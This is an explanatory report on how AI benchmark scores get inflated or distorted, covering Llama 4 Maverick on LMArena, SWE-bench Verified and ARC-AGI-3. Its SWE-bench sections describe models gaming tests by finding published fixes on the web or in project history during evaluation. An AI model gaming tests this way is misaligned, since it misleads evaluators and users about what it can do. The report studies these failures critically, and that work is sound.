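LMArena ranks models by asking the public which of two answers is better, so it has no answer key that a developer could obtain in advance. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, by citing its second place on the leaderboard. As with OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, the score belonged to a version that users could not get, and the version Meta released came 32nd.

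The case also drew attention to developers' separate practice of testing many versions privately and publishing only the best score. This also raises scores, but probably by much less.

### How votes become a ranking

LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

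The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate a score for each AI model from all the votes. This method has the same form as the Elo formula behind Codeforces ratings. On the usual Elo scale, an AI model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Giving each model a single score is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes and found that it understates the gap between closely related models. Based on the two models' results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7%. Developers rely on this kind of comparison when choosing between two versions of their own model. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, though.

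A model's rank, like a person's percentile, depends on who else is in the group. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model on Epoch's own capabilities index, where it was 15th of 101 models at its release and later 160th of 248. It went from being ahead of about 85% of the models to about 35% because newer models had joined the list. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes how a developer can raise a favoured model's rank by entering many slightly weaker ones when a leaderboard ranks by average win rate. Bradley–Terry scores are less exposed to this because they account for the strength of each opponent.

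### Second place and 32nd place

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick's performance for its price, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score was just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

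Meta disclosed the difference, but a reader had to notice the word "experimental" and guess that the downloadable model was a different one. Willison told The Verge that the second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

People who tried the released Maverick soon noticed that it behaved very differently from the version on LMArena. The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* explained the difference by pointing to Meta's sentence about the experimental version, and criticised the company for not releasing that model.

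In an April 8 response quoted on Willison's blog, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to test the released version, and said it would change its rules.

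The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers in the published results were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena has an optional "style control" that adjusts for features such as length and formatting. When it is applied, the model drops from second to fifth. These features therefore account for only part of the model's success with voters, although the adjustment may miss subtler features such as tone.

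By April 12, the released version of Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place fall may overstate the difference for users.

### Whose rule was broken

The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. But LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use by download, through an API or as a service. By that wording, LMArena should not have listed the experimental Maverick there. The policy did not, however, require a model tested before release to be the same as the one released.

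Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score at launch, before the official release, to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The developer must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. This policy would have covered Maverick, but it relies on the developer's word until someone notices a difference.

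That version of the policy still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not mention this option.

Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people saw to companies still adjusting their software to run the models.

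Technical problems like these did affect some scores. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its overall index from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". But such problems can't explain the gap on LMArena, where Meta had entered a different model.

### Twenty-seven private versions

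Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a much broader critique of the site. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 launch, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google being tested on the main leaderboard. Another 16 Meta models were on the leaderboard for images. They found no unreleased models from academic labs.

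A developer can test several candidates in this way, see their scores and publish only the highest one. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is no more than chance would produce. Each score has a 95% interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the gap is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. This fits the argument that a developer with two entries can publish the luckier one. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error and probably reflects some real difference.

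Many of the team worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the developers the study criticised. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed their own model to voters unusually rarely.

They also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) shared about 30%. Developers can use this data to learn what voters ask and which answers they prefer. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on one leaderboard's data can therefore greatly improve results on similar prompts, though the team found little benefit on other tasks. Because ArenaHard uses an AI judge, the experiment doesn't directly measure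 how much the model would gain with human voters.

### What the best of several entries gains

The gain from picking the luckiest entry can be estimated from the standard error of a model's score. If a model wins half of 1,000 votes against opponents of known strength, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point equals about 7 rating points, so the standard error of its score is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes, it is about 6 points.

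Now suppose that a developer enters *N* identical copies, whose chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and publishes the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the model's true score by this much:

| Identical entries | Average gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
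| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so entries. Even 50 entries gain only a few points more than 27.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²) ≈ 23 points, and the highest measured score is on average 2.0 × 23 ≈ 46 points above the mean. Luck accounts for 11² / (20² + 11²), or 23%, of this lead, which is about 11 points. The remaining 35 or so points reflect a real difference in quality.

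Users benefit from those 35 points only if the developer releases the winning version. If it releases an average version instead, the published score is 46 points too high for the model people get. Maverick probably fell to 32nd place mostly because the released version differed from the tested one, which Meta had tuned specifically for conversation. Nobody outside the company can say how much luck added to the tested version's score, because the scores of the other private versions are not public.

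Picking the best of several versions raises the score somewhat less on benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions may need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On LMArena, each version gets its own voters and prompts, so it is more reasonable to assume independence.

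Even a leaderboard with one entry per developer has a milder form of the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score selects for luck as well as ability, so the top model is likely to be somewhat overrated. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that only three were statistically significant, even before adjusting for private testing.

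### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. LMArena argues that any substantial gain beyond this must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

It also objected to the simulation in the paper, whose result depends on how widely it assumes the versions' scores vary. This criticism is fair, because the May 2025 version of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. The first gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. The private scores from the site could show which standard deviation is more realistic, but LMArena or the developers would have to publish them.

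The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about whether it is fair for one developer to choose among 27 candidates while another enters one. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that the weaker of two model families can rank higher this way. LMArena answered that every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

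LMArena also rejected the claim that its policy was secret, since in March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models. Those rules allowed anonymous tests with privately shared results but didn't mention testing many versions at once. LMArena promised to update the rules to mention this.

LMArena also argued that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the error, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. The highest-scoring of 27 identical entries with 2,000 votes each would start about 16 points too high and still be about 8 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes.

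Arena now labels such scores "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, and keeps a public list of retired models. It has not adopted the critics' main proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of versions, for example at three at a time. Yang and Chen suggest a smaller step, in which a leaderboard could ask a developer to report how many candidates it tested and to document how it settled on that set before seeing any results. The leaderboard could then publish a curve showing how many private versions the developer could have tested before the model's lead stopped being statistically significant, under different assumptions about how similar those versions are.

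### LeCun's account

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the same admission and adds that LeCun was leaving to start his own company.

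LeCun describes publishing scores from different versions of a model under one name, which is different from training on test data. Suppose one version scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another scores 65% and 75%. A developer that publishes 80% and 75% has measured both scores correctly, but neither version achieves both. Someone who re-ran the tests on the released model would find that at least one score was too high. A model trained on the test questions could reproduce its published score every time and still do worse on new questions.

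LeCun's quoted remarks are therefore compatible with Al-Dahle's denial. He also doesn't name the benchmarks in those remarks, and LMArena is the only clearly documented case. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI's re-run of Maverick closely matched Meta's score, so there is no sign that Meta used a stronger version for that test.

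## SWE-bench Verified and its changing test settings

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding benchmark in model launches from 2024, but developers kept changing the test while reporting results under the same name. Some changes barely affected scores, but the choice of harness could move a model's score by more than 20 points. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting it because many of the tasks were faulty and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data.

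### How a fix is scored

Each of the 500 tasks is a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests. The first set, which failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, checks whether the model solved the problem. The second set, which passed both before and after, checks whether the model broke anything else. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

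An earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, worked the same way but included many nearly impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three people reviewing each task. OpenAI removed a task if any one reviewer had a serious objection, which eliminated 68% of those reviewed. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept.

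According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the benchmark's tasks within an hour. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

A fix can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers work on three of the projects, which together supply 95 of the tasks.

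### What developers changed

Anthropic has changed its SWE-bench Verified test settings in nearly every release since Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI was more consistent, but until September 2025 it left out 23 of the benchmark's tasks.

| Developer | Model | Tasks | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | Tools for running commands, editing files and planning |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
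| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 runs |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 477 | Extra prompt about checking solutions thoroughly |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 500 | A specific file-editing tool |
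| Google | Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Tools for running commands, editing files and submitting; average of 10 runs |

The number of runs matters least among these differences because it affects only random error. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, random variation between attempts adds a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points to the score from a single run, 0.8 to an average of 5 runs, and 0.4 to an average of 25.

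Reasoning and prompts can change what a model can solve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) compares GPT-5's 74.9% with 69.1% for o3, but according to a note under the chart, only GPT-5 had an extra prompt. OpenAI says the prompt didn't help o3, which makes the comparison reasonable, but it might have helped a rival's model.

The leading models' scores were so close that small effects could decide their order. The launch table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.0% for GPT-5.2 in a row labeled "single attempt". The difference between the highest and lowest of these scores is four tasks.

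### What 23 missing tasks could do to a score

Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the 477 tasks and would have solved *k* of the other 23. Its score on the full set is

(477*s* + *k*) / 500

The full score is lowest if the model would have solved none of the 23 omitted tasks (*k* = 0) and highest if it would have solved them all (*k* = 23), a range of 4.6 points. GPT-5's 74.9% is about 357 solved tasks, which gives a full score between 71.5% and 76.1%. The omission could have raised its published score by as much as 3.4 points or lowered it by as much as 1.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives that model's worst-case score as 52.1%, compared with the published 54.6%. Its best-case score would be 56.7%.

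OpenAI left 23 of the 500 tasks out of GPT-5's launch score because their reference solutions did not run reliably on its computers, and it listed those tasks by name. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had fixed the problem and would report all 500 from then on. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5 a score of 72.8% on the full set, 2.1 points below the launch score. If the two scores are comparable, GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 added tasks. But OpenAI may also have changed the prompt or the harness in between, and chance alone could explain much of the difference.

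Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs, but this makes almost no difference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that omitting them from a public leaderboard would lower GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's omission probably raised GPT-5's score by about two points at most, which is small compared with the effect of a harness but larger than the gap between the leaders in Google's table.

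### Harnesses and hosting companies

In late 2025, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Some earlier gaps were larger. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain measured 33% for an updated DeepSeek-R1 on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. They noticed that some models often failed to call the tools in their harness correctly, and each such failure counts as an unsolved task. A low score can therefore result from poor programming ability or merely from unfamiliarity with the tools.

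For openly available models, the company that hosts the model also affects the score. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored around 80% at two hosts and below 40% at two others. With another model, one host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

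Contrary to its normal practice, Epoch AI counted technical errors, such as requests that a busy host rejected, as wrong answers in this experiment, so a careful tester would see smaller gaps. It also found that hosts had more trouble with newer models, which is a problem because demand for outside scores is highest just after a release.

Outside testers also change their settings. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its harness for SWE-bench Verified and raised the token limits, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch removed the older results from its default chart and labeled the new setup version 2.0.0, whereas the developers' launch tables had no version numbers for their setups.

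### The case for different settings

A developer has good reasons to test a model in its own harness. It trains the model to work with particular tools, and its customers will mostly use the model with those tools. Testing every model in one unfamiliar harness may favour whichever model adapts best. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for measuring the most AI can do. It also warns that a harness tuned for each model may become tuned to the benchmark.

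Launch schedules explain some of the other changes. If a developer plans ten runs and a technical fault spoils three a few days before the release, it may well publish the average of the remaining seven. This does little harm as long as the developer states how many runs it averaged.

Neither reason justifies putting scores from different setups in one row without a warning. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same Google table has one row for a common harness and another for the best result that each developer reported with a harness of its choice. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, has 64.7% in the first row and 77.3% in the second. Both numbers are useful, and a reader can see that 12.6 points depend on the harness. (The harness also matters a great deal for GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.)

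### Why OpenAI stopped reporting it

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible and published its findings on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

**Faulty tasks.** OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that aren't in the issue description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't include. One task's tests cover three issues that the original human fix resolved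 together, but the model is given only one of them.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI had picked because a model struggled with them, and it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, after checking 40 that none of five leading systems had solved. The higher estimate is based on far more reviewing, though reviewers will always differ on what a programmer could reasonably infer.

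OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably been trained on the tasks, since the projects and their fixes are public. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) also cautions that scores might reflect recall from training. OpenAI's suspicion grew when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

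OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the answers in front of it, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't given too much away. All three models turned out to know some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a human fix exactly from a fragment of the issue.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of an issue and its fix, including line numbers, from the task's identifier.
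- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word.

The Claude example is the weakest of the three. The lines that Opus quoted were in the public code until the human fix deleted them, so a model taking the test could have read them there. Quoting them from memory shows that Opus knew the project's code well, but not necessarily that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. Its evidence is stronger for the exposure than for the size of the effect, because OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model remembered or how much that added to its score. The 31 near-impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, give a rough idea of the effect for GPT-5.2, though the model may have solved some of them by guessing well.

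OpenAI was also slightly behind Anthropic on the benchmark at the time, which gave it a reason to prefer another one. But it published evidence against its own model as well as others, and later scores support its case. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, a score he credited to Anthropic. A model with that score fails only about 30 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible, the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82. Either the model remembered what the tests required, or it was very good at guessing what they required, or the auditors were too strict.

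### Looking up the fix during the test

A model may find a fix during the test even if the fix was not in its training data. According to The Decoder, IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the projects' later commits, where the model read the solutions. Epoch AI deletes later commits and blocks network access in its own runs.

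The most detailed measurement comes from Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and its own model, Composer. It covers two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, rather than SWE-bench Verified. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. When Jain removed the history and blocked the internet except for downloads of software packages, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

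The auditor counted 63% of Opus 4.8's successes as relying on a fix it had looked up. These successes made up about 55% of all tasks, but the score dropped by only 14 points without access to such fixes. If the other successes were unaffected, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had looked up a fix without looking anything up. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, therefore overstated the finding when it told buyers that they had paid for "lookup speed, not reasoning". The 14-point drop may itself slightly overstate the cheating, since blocking the web also cuts off ordinary documentation.

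The effect on comparisons between models is more serious. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the web and the project history. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 in the open setup and 3.6 points behind in the closed one. Cursor has an interest in promoting its private benchmark, but the study does little to promote Composer, which had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

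### The replacements

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark released by the data company Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* accordingly reports a score of 57.7% on the benchmark.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on July 8, 2026, less than five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no successor. The best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Engineers flagged 249 tasks, and a review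 by AI agents under human supervision flagged 200. Some of the faults make a correct fix fail, but others let an incomplete one pass, so the true scores could be higher or lower than published. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Reporting on SWE-bench Pro is no more uniform than it was on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% in Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5, as reproduced by Wombatech, and 87.1% and 73.0% in Cursor's two setups. The three scores span 17.9 points, more than the 10.6-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's table.

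Outsiders have done more than developers to standardise the test. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs every model on SWE-bench Pro in the same command-line harness, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The creators of SWE-bench similarly maintain a separate leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, where each model gets a minimal harness and no special tools.

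Terminal-Bench now appears in several developers' launch tables, and its settings vary too. OpenAI charts GPT-5.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 both as a single agent and as four agents working in parallel, and labels the two setups.

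## GPT-6 Astra's launch scores and ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, by 37 points, compared with the 10 or 20 points often seen on coding benchmarks. The argument over the right harness began in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that two settings had raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra and got 99.9% with such settings and 62.7% without them, but OpenAI's launch post gave only the higher score.

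### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games that require no language or specialist knowledge. The player, a person or a model, sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Random play sometimes solves the first level, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

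Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 for a yearly competition and uses the other 55 for official scores. It calls this last set "semi-private" because it has to send the games to developers' servers to test their models.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level score as

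(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scorer applies it afterwards.) Only actions in the game count, so reasoning between them doesn't lower the score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level counts as an action.

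Later levels carry more weight. Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a model finishes them in 16, 20, 25, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1.15, 1, 0.64, 1 and 0.25. ARC Prize weights each by its level number, so the game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 0.69

The model solved the whole game and scored 69%. A model can score at most 100% on each game, and its benchmark score is the average over all games.

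To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because the level would have earned 4% at most. But stopping the model also prevents it from playing the later levels.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at puzzle games. It reviewed Sol's attempts and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blamed much of the trouble on the official harness.

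That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The record still included Sol's past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 40 past grids at most.

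OpenAI turned on two settings in its API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. One could add that the human testers also remembered their plans from one move to the next.

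ARC Prize tested without a harness because it had promised in the paper that official scores would use none. It reasoned that a system with general intelligence shouldn't need help designed for the task. It had also seen how much a harness could change scores. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. The harness evidently suited some games and not others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one version of a game it had failed, but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

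François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general API settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that any customer can use. He said that using different settings for different developers would create "a potential parity issue", but that he would accept this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which seems right because retained reasoning gives a model no outside information about the games.

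OpenAI's own figure for Sol, 38.3%, came from public games, which ARC Prize excludes from official scores because developers can study them. The Decoder reported in its headline that Sol beat Opus 5, whose 30.2% was an official score on hidden games. With the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the hidden ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol's official score would have been about 22%, well below Opus 5's.

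### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published two sets of results for Astra on launch day, September 3, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for handling long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

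| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

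The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort setting did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning and the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Its six scores average 98.3%, and each comes from a single run, so 99.9% may be the luckiest of six similar results.

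Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with reasoning turned off as at low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, the Standard score partly measures how well a model records useful information in its replies for later use.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model plays with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them.

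Astra also ran in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and model the patrols. ARC Prize treats this as a test of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol, Astra's predecessor, used the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3% on the public games. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's 7.8%. Astra is much better than Sol at these games under both sets of conditions, though the size of the gap depends on which scores are compared.

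### What "human parity" means

OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The 96% comes from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, while the post's 99.9% score comes from the run at high effort.

The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested at a centre in San Francisco, but only about ten played each game. For each level, the baseline is one person's action count, the median among those who completed the level. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. People who gave up or ran out of time don't affect the baseline.

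ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one.

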